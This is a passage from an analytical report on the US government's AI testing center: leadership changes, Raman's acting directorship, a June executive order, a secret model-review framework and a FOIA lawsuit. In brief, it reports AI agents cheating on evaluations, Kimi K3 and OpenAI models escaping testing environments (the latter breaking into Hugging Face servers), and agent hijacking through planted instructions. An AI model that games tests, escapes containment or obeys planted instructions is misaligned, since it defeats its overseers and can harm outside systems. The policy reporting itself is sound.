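- She also asked whether he supported a bipartisan bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, that would write the center into law. He said he looked forward to working with her on AI legislation.
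- Senator Ed Markey asked about NIST's tests of facial recognition systems, and whether the public would keep full access to the results. Raman said he did not know the status of that work and promised leadership in measuring AI, as Biometric Update's *NIST nominee pressed on AI standards, facial recognition oversight* recounts. Markey said he was disappointed.
- On the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, Raman said he was "not in a position" to comment.

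Nominees are usually this cautious, and Raman was just as guarded about reported limits on foreign researchers at NIST, although he had come to the United States as a foreign student himself. But Markey's question became relevant to the center too, after later reports of an order to stop publishing its findings. Raman's answer in March doesn't show whether he would support such an order.

The center was a small part of Raman's confirmation. Senators from both parties spent more effort on the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a NIST program that helps small manufacturers. The administration had held back the program's funding. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Republican Questions for the Record* (2026) is entirely about the program.

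### How well his experience fits the center

ASME thought Raman's reputation for building partnerships between universities and industry would suit NIST's mission. It was assessing his fit for the institute as a whole, and it was hardly neutral, since it had made him a fellow and an associate editor of one of its journals.

His background in measurement is a qualification for leading the center. A microscope reading depends on the tip, the beam and the formula as well as on the sample, and Raman spent much of his career working out how the instrument and the formula can make readings misleading. An AI model's test score similarly depends on the prompts, the tools the model can use and how testers grade its answers. The comparison is limited, though, because AI agents sometimes cheat on tests.

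Raman had run an organization much larger than the center and had long experience recruiting scientists. He had also rewritten the college's promotion criteria to reward the impact of research over the number of publications. But a university dean has little practice in defending a small office's role among more powerful agencies, and the center had lost influence even under Fall, who knew the government well.

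Like Fall and unlike Burns, Raman had no evident experience in testing AI models. His listed research interests, patents and academic posts do not include it, and his statements to the Senate about measuring AI were general.

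## The resignation and the handover, 20 July 2026

Fall's resignation became public on Monday 20 July, less than three weeks after Commerce lifted the last of its controls on Anthropic's models. Two outlets presented the news as their own scoop. Mitchell, who had reported in the Daily Signal in April that Fall had been selected, cited two unnamed sources. Axios had confirmation from a Commerce spokesperson, Benno Kass. *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*, Johnson's CyberScoop article, credits Axios with the first report and says Axios cited sources. Axios later added a statement from the department, so it probably published before Commerce had one ready.

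By 3 p.m. in Washington, the department had confirmed the departure to MLex, a news service that covers regulation, and said it was looking for a new leader (Whitford, 2026, *US AI standards director Chris Fall departs after brief tenure*).

The published accounts quote only one sentence from its statement. Another spokesperson, Kristen Eichamer, told Axios that after Fall's departure Raman "will continue to oversee CAISI and will serve as Acting CAISI Director". The Daily Signal and CyberScoop received the same sentence. Raman already had authority over CAISI as NIST's director, and he now also held the CAISI post that reported to him.

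The statement did not give Fall's last day. Axios wrote that he "is resigning", and MeriTalk wrote that Raman would take over when Fall left, so Fall may have stayed a little beyond 20 July.

Johnson noted that Commerce gave no details about the circumstances either, and a Trump spokesperson declined to comment to Reuters, according to Quartz (2026). In April a Commerce official had thanked Burns for being willing to serve. The sentence about Raman does not thank Fall, though reporters often cut such courtesies.

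### The claim that the job was temporary

Axios called the departure abrupt, but the same story cited an unnamed Commerce official who said that the department had always intended Fall's appointment to be temporary and that Raman had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. The Hill also reported that the post was always meant to be temporary, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). This is weak corroboration, since The Hill may have heard it from the same official.

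Commerce's public statements in the spring do not support the claim that Fall was a caretaker. When the department announced his appointment in April, it told MeriTalk that he had the leadership needed to ensure that America leads the world in evaluating frontier models, which would be an odd description of a caretaker. On 5 May, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* quoted "CAISI Director Chris Fall", without "acting" or "interim", on scaling up the center's work. The department did use the word "acting" for Raman in July.

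The title does not settle whether Commerce expected Fall to stay, though. The Senate does not confirm the center's director, so Commerce could give the full title to somebody it expected to keep for only a few months. It also had a reason not to announce a short stay, because AI companies and other agencies would have taken a stopgap less seriously. Fall's appointment does look like a stopgap, because Commerce needed somebody within days of dropping Burns and chose a man who had filled acting posts in the government before.

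The best evidence for the official's version is Raman's review of candidates, if it happened as described. Raman had taken his oath only 20 days before the resignation, and even if he started work on 1 June, as Purdue's date suggests, he had been at NIST for only seven weeks. He must therefore have begun looking for Fall's successor almost as soon as he arrived, perhaps during the dispute with Anthropic. In that case the department was expecting the resignation, though it seemed abrupt to the public.

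But the review shows only that by early July Commerce expected to replace Fall, not that it had planned to do so in April. If Fall had given notice in June, or if Lutnick had lost confidence in him that month, Raman would still have been reviewing candidates.

A planned handover would also normally have a successor ready. Commerce had none on 20 July, and the vacancy then lasted much longer than the few weeks the department had predicted. It is hard to see why anyone would have planned to give the center to Raman, who was still learning to run the whole of NIST. Most likely, Commerce came to regard Fall as a stopgap, possibly from the start, and he left before it was ready. The official's use of the word "always" has the least support.

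The word "resigned" also doesn't establish whether Fall wanted to leave. According to MeriTalk, he was the second director of the center to resign in three months. The first, Burns, reportedly resigned because the White House told him to.

### Why Fall might have left

Neither Axios nor the Daily Signal reported a quarrel or a dismissal. After giving the news, Mitchell mentioned the export controls on Anthropic and the praise that, according to the company, the center's researchers had given its safeguards. Mitchell offers no evidence that Fall's staff had embarrassed Lutnick by approving a product he had banned, though a reader could infer it from that passage. Axios reported on 18 June, six days after the ban, that Fall was holding technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick worked on the dispute abroad. That counts against the inference, because it shows that Fall's department still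 trusted him with some part in the talks after the ban.

Frustration is a more plausible motive. The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that NIST announced on 5 May were the main public achievement of Fall's time at the center. Later that month, their details disappeared from the center's website. Quartz says the center removed them, while The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* says the Commerce Department deleted the page. Both say nobody explained why. Trump's executive order in June gave the main role in testing to other agencies, and reports that month said the center could no longer publish its findings.

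The center was also left out of Gold Eagle, the White House program on software vulnerabilities. CNBC pointed this out on the day Fall resigned, according to PYMNTS. Quartz, also citing CNBC, adds that Gold Eagle would let the government decide which partners may use the most capable models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If that is right, the omission was significant, because the office that tests those models had no named role in the program that would control access to them.

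Johnson saw the center's position differently. In his account, it had quietly become a key hub for assessing threats from AI, and the White House had raised the standing of its work as a way to tell which new models are a real advance in cyber and other abilities. His view has some merit, since a government that restricts models by their abilities needs somebody to measure them. But officials can want the measurements without giving the people who make them a say, and that is roughly what happened in June. Fall had once run the Energy Department's Office of Science and could reasonably have found the job too small, though there is no direct evidence of this.

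### Reactions

Fall ran a testing office outside the White House and was never its point person for AI policy and research. During the Anthropic dispute, Lutnick, Bessent and others close to the president made the decisions. Some of the first commentary exaggerated what the government lost when Fall left. PYMNTS wrote that his departure left the White House without a clear point person, because David Sacks had stepped down as its AI and crypto czar in March and had no successor.

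The Next Web was more careful, saying that the government had lost an experienced official when the White House already lacked a focal point. It also argued that AI policy jobs in the administration had become unusually precarious, and gave Burns and Sacks as its other examples. Burns is a good example, but Sacks is a weaker one because he was still advising Trump during the dispute in June.

Its practical objection was that the handover gave two demanding jobs to one man, who had only taken charge of NIST at the end of June. This is the strongest criticism of the arrangement, and it applies regardless of why Fall left. The Next Web thought the outcome of Raman's caretaker role would depend on who got the permanent job and how much authority the administration gave them.

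Before Fall resigned, some members of Congress were trying to make the center less dependent on the administration in office. One of them, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had called for a law making the center a permanent unit of NIST, according to MeriTalk's report on the resignation. Such a law would have made it harder for Commerce to let the center decline while the post was vacant, though it would not have kept Fall in the job.

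Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, wrote to the Commerce Department about the center on 13 August. The Democrats on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the letter. Khanna (2026) cites the reports of Burns's removal and Fall's resignation, and complains that the center's test results are no longer published. His main example is Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in late July. The center and Britain's AI Security Institute tested it together that month and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Khanna writes that the model escaped from a testing environment in August.

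Kimi K3 is a good example of why the center's work matters, but it supports the rest of Khanna's complaint less well. The joint test took place in the month Fall resigned, so the center could still do its job during the change of leadership. Khanna could also quote the finding, so at least some results were still getting out. His complaint about publication in general is stronger, since Senator Budd had raised the same worry in June.

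### Fall's move to CSIS

On 13 October, twelve weeks after the resignation, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS, 2026) announced that Fall had joined its Economic Security and Technology Department as vice president. CSIS is a large Washington think tank that works mainly on foreign policy and security. The department covers trade, energy, innovation and strategic technologies, and includes the Wadhwani AI Center.

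The post probably involves more management than research. When CSIS hired Jen Berlin as a vice president in the same department, it described the role as shaping the department's strategy, making it run better and extending its influence (CSIS 2025), which is work that would suit Fall.

Fall does not appear to have said publicly why he resigned, and his move to CSIS does little to explain it. He may have been talking to CSIS before July, or he may have started looking for a job only after he left. Officials often take think tank jobs whether or not they leave on good terms.

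## What Raman took charge of as acting director

The Commerce Department does not appear to have published a separate mandate for the acting director. In its July statement, the department gave Raman the title and said he would continue to oversee the center. An internal order may specify more. The head of an office normally answers for all of its work, so the best public guide to Raman's duties is the center's list of tasks.

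The center's page under its current name, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists almost the same six tasks that Lutnick announced in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The acting director is responsible for all six, which range from agreements with developers to dealings with other agencies and foreign governments. The list does not rank the tasks and the center has a small staff, so much of the job must be deciding which models to test and how thoroughly.

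### One person in two posts

Because Raman held both posts, a request for staff or a warning about a model now had to pass through one official instead of two to get from the center to Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Raman, an under secretary, also outranked Fall.

A full-time director, though, can argue for the center before the head of NIST, who has to weigh its needs against those of six laboratories. Raman now had to do both. In the spring he had not told Senator Hickenlooper how he would balance the center's work with that of the Information Technology Laboratory, a decision in which he now had a stake as the center's acting director.

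He also had little time for the center because he was still new to running NIST. He probably spent less than half his week on the center. Senior staff such as Andrew Kane, its chief of staff, probably handled daily management.

White House officials probably limited Raman's authority over the center, too. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarizes a report in The Information, cites a senior Commerce official as saying that around April, Lutnick invited two White House officials to co-manage the center. They were Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, the head of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The invitation doesn't show how much the two men actually managed, and the official gave this account only in October. But the account fits what happened in June, when, according to Gizmodo's summary of a Wall Street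 Journal story, Cairncross was one of the officials who told the center to stop publishing its reports. When Senator Budd objected, he wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios and only copied Lutnick. By November, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

### How an evaluation runs

Raman inherited testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The OpenAI and Anthropic agreements date from 2024, but the center had renegotiated them to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. A spokesperson said in May that they "reflect updated MOUs" (memorandums of understanding), according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the parts of an evaluation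 but not a fixed procedure.

A developer gives the center access to a model before releasing it to the public. NIST's announcement includes no minimum period for this early access, so the time for testing presumably depends on the agreement and the developer's schedule.

The developer often supplies a version with some or all of its safeguards removed. The public version refuses many dangerous requests, so testing it measures the model's willingness to help as well as its ability. Suppose a model could complete 60 of 100 hacking tasks, but its safeguards made it refuse 50 of those 60. Testers would record 10 successes with the public version and 60 with all safeguards removed, and an attacker who found a jailbreak might also get all 60. Testers still need the version with safeguards to check whether those safeguards hold, and the center's researchers ran this kind of test on Fable 5.

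The center leads only unclassified evaluations, but the agreements also support testing in classified settings, which matters when the test material is secret. For instance, a realistic test of whether a model could help attack a military network may need details that the government cannot put on an ordinary computer.

Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), an interagency group of experts that the center convenes. Other agencies employ people who can tell whether a model's answer about a pathogen would help someone make a weapon, which an AI researcher may not be able to do.

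The center then shares its findings with the developer, who decides whether to change the product. The center can also keep assessing the model after release, which is useful because users try things that testers did not, as Amazon's researchers did within days of Fable 5's release.

By 5 May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that companies had not yet released. This probably does not mean that 40 models were each tested before launch, because one model can go through several evaluations, and NIST gave the number just after describing agreements that also cover assessments after release and other research. If the count began with the first agreements, in August 2024, the center finished about two evaluations a month, a respectable pace for a small office, but the number doesn't measure how thorough the tests were. Most of the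 evaluations never became public reports, and outsiders could check few of the results even before the center stopped publishing its research, a halt that ABC News reported in November.

Raman also took over work that has little to do with unreleased models. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* mentions a partnership with the nonprofit OpenMined on evaluating AI systems without exposing confidential data. Another partnership, with the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for federal agencies, covers how to evaluate AI systems. The center had also started an AI Agent Standards Initiative to make agents secure and able to work with one another, and had asked for public comments on draft practices for automated benchmark tests. This is ordinary work for a measurement institute and suits Raman's background better than the disputes over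 frontier models do.

### The June executive order

Seven weeks before Fall resigned, Trump had changed who was responsible for much of the government's testing. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, gave three departments 60 days to set up a review system for the most capable models. They were the Treasury, the Pentagon, acting through the NSA, and Homeland Security, acting through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Under the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), they had to produce:

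- a classified benchmarking process, which would measure models' advanced cyber capabilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model";
- a voluntary framework, through which developers could ask whether a model in development was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" that would get it early.

Trusted partners get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure before attackers get the same tools. The government's 30 days come before the partners' access, which is earlier than some summaries of the order suggest. The Next Web, for example, wrote that companies would hand over models 30 days before release. Under the order, a developer that planned to give a model to its partners on 1 October could open it to the government from 1 September, and the public might get it some time after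 1 October. BGR Group (2026), a lobbying firm, notes that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had pushed for 14.

The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) questioned whether the government might still use the reviews to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions. Commerce's action against Anthropic ten days after the signing made that worry more concrete. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described the result as a system of soft compliance, in which a company cannot really refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk. Gao (2026) reported her view for Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet.

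The order does not mention the center. The closest it comes is requiring the three departments to consult the commerce secretary "through" NIST's director. According to BGR Group, the May draft did not include the commerce secretary among those consulted.

The order also leaves NIST without a guaranteed say in one determination. It assigns that determination to the NSA's director, who must consult the president's science and technology assistant, CISA's director and Cairncross, but not Commerce. The wording is loose enough that readers disagree about what the determination is. The most natural reading is that the NSA decides where the threshold for a covered model lies. Senator Budd, in a letter from his office, took it to mean that the NSA decides when to share results with developers and researchers.

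Raman's double role helped a little here. The departments had to consult him as NIST's director, and from 20 July he also ran the office with the relevant test results, though by then only twelve days remained before the deadline.

The order formally left the center a good deal of work. The new benchmarking covered only cyber capabilities, so the center kept its assessments of foreign models and its tests of whether models could help with biological and chemical weapons. Its agreements with the five developers also remained in place. The new benchmarking overlapped with the center's work on cybersecurity, which was the government's main worry about AI that summer. Gizmodo reported that some officials thought the order had assigned a new group to do what the center was already doing. The center would probably keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies.

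CISA, one of the agencies that received the work, was in poor shape to do it. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, points out that the administration had cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials. The NSA is far stronger, and Budd praised its expertise. But he also wanted the center to keep working alongside it, because the center's experts had earned the trust of leading developers. His division of labor makes sense, since the NSA is well placed to judge how dangerous a cyberattack would be and the center already had the agreements under which companies hand over their models. The order allows the three departments to coordinate with other agencies "as appropriate", so they could have used the center this way but did not have to.

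The same order led to Gold Eagle, the vulnerability program launched in July. The order required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with the AI industry within 30 days, in consultation with Cairncross, the NSA and CISA. It did not require the Treasury to consult Commerce, which may explain why the center was missing from the list of participating agencies that Morris discusses in *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*.

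### A framework shown only to companies

On 3 August the White House said it had completed the voluntary framework by the deadline, but would not publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through the text with more than ten companies, including Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people who attended those meetings or heard about them.

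Their accounts, as Axios reported them, describe a framework for closed models, which outsiders cannot download. It covers models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it defines neither criterion clearly. During the government's review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, few employees would have access, and detailed logs would record who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the finished product. Testers can better judge how a nearly finished model's safeguards will work, but the developer then has little time to fix a serious problem.

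The framework excludes open models, whose weights (the numbers that determine a model's behavior) anyone can download. Mitchell reports that officials told companies the framework might include such models later. The exclusion left Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 to the center.

According to Gao, Cairncross, Bessent and Lutnick jointly led the reviews. One of the three was Raman's superior, but neither Axios nor Mitchell mentions Raman or the center in describing the August meetings.

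Companies were giving the government early access to their models before the framework existed. Forlini (2026) reports in Fortune that officials worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July. Google said later that month that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Developers now had two voluntary routes to a government review, one through the center's agreements and one through the new framework. There was no public explanation of how they fit together. Some people in the industry told Mitchell that officials had given little guidance on how the framework would work. Others thought this was natural for rules that would change with the technology.

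### The freedom-of-information dispute

The secrecy drew criticism from both parties. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw none to hide how the program works. Five Democratic senators asked the White House what criteria it used to evaluate models. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led a joint letter asking for the framework's release, according to Semafor.

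Sam Hammond, AI policy director at the Foundation for American Innovation, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that often goes to court over threats to democratic institutions, filed its own requests with four agencies on 7 August. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) begins by asking for the framework's complete text.

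It sued on 1 September to speed up the response. The defendants were Cairncross's office, Kratsios's office, the Treasury, and the Commerce bureau that administers export controls. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) presents the framework as a way for the executive branch to choose, without oversight from Congress, which companies may release their products.

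Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) relies heavily on the administration's own statements. The executive order classifies the benchmarking but does not say the framework is classified. When Axios asked about this in August, a White House official replied that the White House would not necessarily "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified. The complaint also argues that delay would make the records useless, because companies release new frontier models every few weeks or months and each release may bring another secret review.

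Protect Democracy's safety argument concerns a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI and outside evaluators published detailed accounts of what went wrong, but researchers trying to prevent a repeat could not find out whether the government's reviews checked for such behavior. The complaint is fair, though publishing the framework might not resolve it, since the benchmarks would remain classified.

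The framework was still secret on 10 September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. That month the two sides reached an agreement in the lawsuit, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms on which AI companies joined Gold Eagle, the documents identifying trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programs.

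On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite the September agreement. The office's letter also covered the other three defendants. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on Bot Mutiny, a little-known site that covers AI disputes, draws on the letter and its index to report that the agencies withheld 30 records totaling 60 pages.

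| Records withheld | Pages | Grounds claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The voluntary framework, dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privilege |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | Privilege |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, from 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | National security; the same 2015 law; confidential business information |

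The government's case looks strongest for the messages about trusted partners. The government says the names come from confidential customer lists that companies gave to Cairncross's office, and attackers would learn from a published list which organizations have early access to the most capable models.

The case for withholding the framework itself is weaker. The national security exemption protects only properly classified information, and a White House official described the framework as unclassified in August. Officials may have classified some or all of it since then, but they had also gone through it with staff from more than ten companies.

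The privilege claim is harder to judge. Hammond told Mitchell that final agency decisions of this kind are "textbook public records". That is a good answer to the letter's claim that the framework is part of an internal deliberation, because agencies had finished it and started explaining it to companies. It is a less complete answer to the letter's claim that the framework is a presidential communication. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds as of 6 November.

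The government cited the draft executive order as its record of the legal authority for the framework and Gold Eagle. If the four defendants have no fuller legal analysis, the framework may have little legal support beyond the president's instructions. That would be a poor basis for a program companies are afraid to refuse, though it might be enough for a truly voluntary one.

The lawsuit is unlikely to reveal what Raman or the center contributed to the framework. Protect Democracy sued Commerce's export control bureau but not NIST, so the defendants did not have to search NIST's files for any advice he gave.

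## The center under Raman, August to December 2026

As acting director, Raman does not appear to have given any prominent speech, interview or testimony about the center's work between late July and early December. In November, ABC News described the vacancy without naming him, referring to him only as the head of the center's parent institute. The center's web page does not mention him.

The changes visible to outsiders came from Trump and White House officials, and the most important one came before Raman took over. Raman may have made many internal decisions, such as which models to test. An acting official also has good reason not to remake an office that a successor is supposed to take over within weeks.

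### The halt to public reports

On 9 June 2026 Amrith Ramkumar reported in the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the center to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. The Journal linked the halt to a growing fear that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. Gizmodo's summary, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, describes the halt as a pause while the government carried out Trump's executive order on AI testing. It quotes White House spokeswoman Liz Huston as saying that numerous agencies contribute to the success of the president's AI agenda, a remark that does not address the halt.

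The security reason makes sense for some reports. An attacker could use a detailed account of what a model can do to decide which model to use and for what. But testers can leave out the dangerous details and still publish an overall result.

The pause also lasted longer than its stated purpose seems to require. The White House said on 3 August that it had completed the testing framework the order called for, but ABC News was still reporting in November that the center had stopped publishing its research. Officials may have considered the order only partly carried out, since it also calls for continuing classified tests, or the pause may have become normal practice without an announcement.

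### What came out in July

The halt was only partial. On 17 July, NIST released the center's assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. This was more than five weeks after the Journal's story and three days before Fall resigned.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out on 16 June. Its overall abilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, in December 2025. Its cyber abilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier, in February 2026.

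To compare models over time, the center uses a scale on which 400 points represent a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. If one model has an even chance of solving a problem, a model that scores 400 points higher has odds of ten to one, or a chance of about 91%. If the weaker model's chance is 20%, the stronger one's is about 71%. A chart on this scale shows whether the gap between American and Chinese models is growing or shrinking, which is hard to judge from separate test scores.

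GLM-5.2 seemed harder to jailbreak and hijack than other Chinese open-weight models the center had tested. Hijacking means taking control of an AI agent by planting instructions in material it reads. But NIST warned that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust.

If officials were worried about helping attackers, they should have stopped a report like this one, because a would-be attacker could learn from it that a free model is about as good at hacking as a leading American model from four months earlier, and that the free model's safeguards can be removed. The most likely explanation is that the halt was mainly about American models, and that officials were still willing to publicize what the center learned about Chinese ones.

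The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 fits that explanation. It also came out in July, probably just after Raman became acting director, since Khanna dates the model's release to late that month. It may be the only model assessment the center published in his first few months. In late November, the news section of the center's page on NIST's website still featured the GLM-5.2 report, released four months earlier.

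The center's silence on American models deprived outsiders of useful information. Senator Budd, a North Carolina Republican, argued in a letter from his office that open findings help later researchers and strengthen the whole field of AI testing. He gave the example of the center's published research on serious security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and said businesses could use it to avoid unsafe products. The same reasoning applies to a hospital or a bank choosing between two American models.

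ABC News compares the center with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. The center never had the power to set binding standards. Publishing its results was one of its few ways to pressure a developer, because customers and competitors would read them.

### Questions from Congress

Budd, who supported the administration's security aims, wrote on 26 June to ask the White House to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible". He sent copies to Bessent, Lutnick, the homeland security secretary, the White House chief of staff and the director of the NSA. His letter came before August, when ABC News says Congress started asking why the reports had stopped.

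Khanna's letter of 13 August was harsher, but its main complaint about publication covered only propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Under the AI Action Plan, the center was supposed to study whether these models follow Chinese Communist Party talking points, and to publish its evaluations "as appropriate". Khanna cited reports that the center's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer included such findings.

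The center's small staff may have made this omission because they put hacking tests first. The words "as appropriate" also left the center free to withhold results. Fear of cyberattacks and biological weapons does not explain the omission, since knowing that a chatbot avoids a political subject would not help anyone build a weapon.

Khanna asked Lutnick, rather than Raman, to answer four sets of questions by 1 September:

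- What justified removing Burns and Fall, taking down the documents about testing agreements, and blocking the center's reports?
- How did the department respond to Kimi K3's security problems, and how would it keep later Chinese models from causing similar incidents?
- How would it measure and reduce the risks from advanced Chinese open-weight models while the center had no permanent director?
- Would the center test future Chinese models for disinformation and propaganda?

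The first question implies that the White House removed Fall, although the letter says earlier that he resigned. The question about blocked reports was fair, and the administration should have been able to answer it without revealing test results. It is unclear whether Lutnick replied. In November the White House did not respond to ABC News' specific questions about the center.

### A new name

On 29 September Trump signed an executive order requiring agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the order also barred them from acknowledging the older term.

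NIST's main web page on AI, which dates from 2017, is now called *Super intelligence*. NIST last changed the page on the afternoon of 30 September, the day after Trump's order. The center probably got its new name at about the same time, and by 12 October Reuters was calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The order was almost certainly the reason for the center's new name, though NIST or the Commerce Department may have chosen the exact words, which keep the old acronym but add an S. As NIST's director, Raman was responsible for carrying out the change there, but he does not appear to have commented on it.

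The center's tasks stayed the same in substance. By late November the old term had been replaced in the mission statement, but much of the rest was unchanged. NIST's page for the center still featured an article about cheating on "AI Agent Evaluations", and NIST's renamed topic page still linked to the AI Risk Management Framework.

The new vocabulary is a small handicap for an institute that specializes in measurement, because the center would need another word if a much more powerful kind of system appeared. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI that is far better than people at almost everything. The center now says on its page that it will assess "adversary SI systems", which in practice means products like GLM-5.2.

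### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump also met AI executives at a White House lunch on 29 September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control. He wanted the companies to commit to what he called "tremendous self-policing". Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed a one-page safety accord, probably at that meeting. Stan reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign, and that the accord has no penalties or timeline.

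The administration has not said how it will check whether the companies keep their promises, as ABC News pointed out more than a month later. The center would be an obvious choice for at least the technical part. It already had testing agreements with four of the six signers, counting Musk's company xAI. The other two signers, Meta and Nvidia, had no such agreement, and Microsoft, the center's fifth partner, refused to sign the accord.

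Trump gave the job of following up to a new body. On Sunday 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force, as reported in CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Its four leaders are

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence;
- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law;
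- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and technology;
- Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director.

The Force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and the operators of critical infrastructure. When Trump announced it, it had no budget and no legal authority. The White House said in November that he had since formally established it, but only Congress could give it legal powers of its own.

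Its leaders do have powers in their regular jobs. Ferguson's FTC was already investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, over AI agents that had escaped their testing environments. Stan notes that it is awkward for the same man to investigate the two companies and coordinate with them. His dual role may also make the accord slightly more enforceable than its text suggests, since the FTC could investigate a company that ignores a public safety promise.

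Raman and the center do not appear to have a formal part in the Force, and none of the Force's four leaders comes from the Commerce Department. The new arrangement also weakened the center's claim to a broader role. Transformer had listed coordinating federal agencies on AI risks as one of the center's theoretical responsibilities. In October Trump made Clayton his AI czar and told him to coordinate government efforts to keep the country ahead in AI. The White House also asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of outside experts, for a report on AI's risks.

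The center's work on standards may also face competition. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may allow industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. Such an organization writes and enforces rules for its own industry, usually under a government agency's supervision. American stockbrokers have one, overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Clayton chaired during Trump's first term.

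An AI version would need reliable tests, which the center could supply. But the AI version could also hire its own testers, leaving the center with little to do in this area. The center's role would depend largely on whether the government required members to accept outside testing, and there was no public plan to do so.

### The plan to move three officials

On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios, the science adviser, and Cairncross, the cyber director. Reuters, which summarized the story, could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department for comment. Nobody has published the three officials' names.

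A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with Commerce had shown that the center's leadership needed to be closer to the people who make AI decisions. In the same story, a senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross in April to co-manage the center. Each account favors the institution it came from. If both are true, either six months of shared management had not solved the coordination problem, or little of the management had actually been shared.

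Under the plan, Raman would remain acting director but lose much of his control over the work if the three were the senior staff he relied on for daily management.

It is unclear whether the move took place. On 8 November ABC News carried an Associated Press report that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to "an office of the White House". This could be the October plan in a looser form, or a first step toward it. Based on the earlier story, the office is probably Kratsios's or Cairncross's.

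The Associated Press relied on two former government officials who knew about the continuing conversations and asked for anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions. Two unnamed sources are weak evidence, but The Information had heard of a similar plan from someone inside the White House. Together, the two stories make it likely that the White House was taking closer control of the center, though the details are uncertain.

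In late November, NIST's official description of the center still did not reflect the informal arrangement. It listed Kratsios's Office of Science and Technology Policy as one of several bodies the center coordinates with, and did not mention Cairncross's office. An informal arrangement doesn't require anyone to update the page. It also leaves Lutnick and Raman formally answerable for work that other officials may be directing, which makes it harder for Congress to find out who made a decision.

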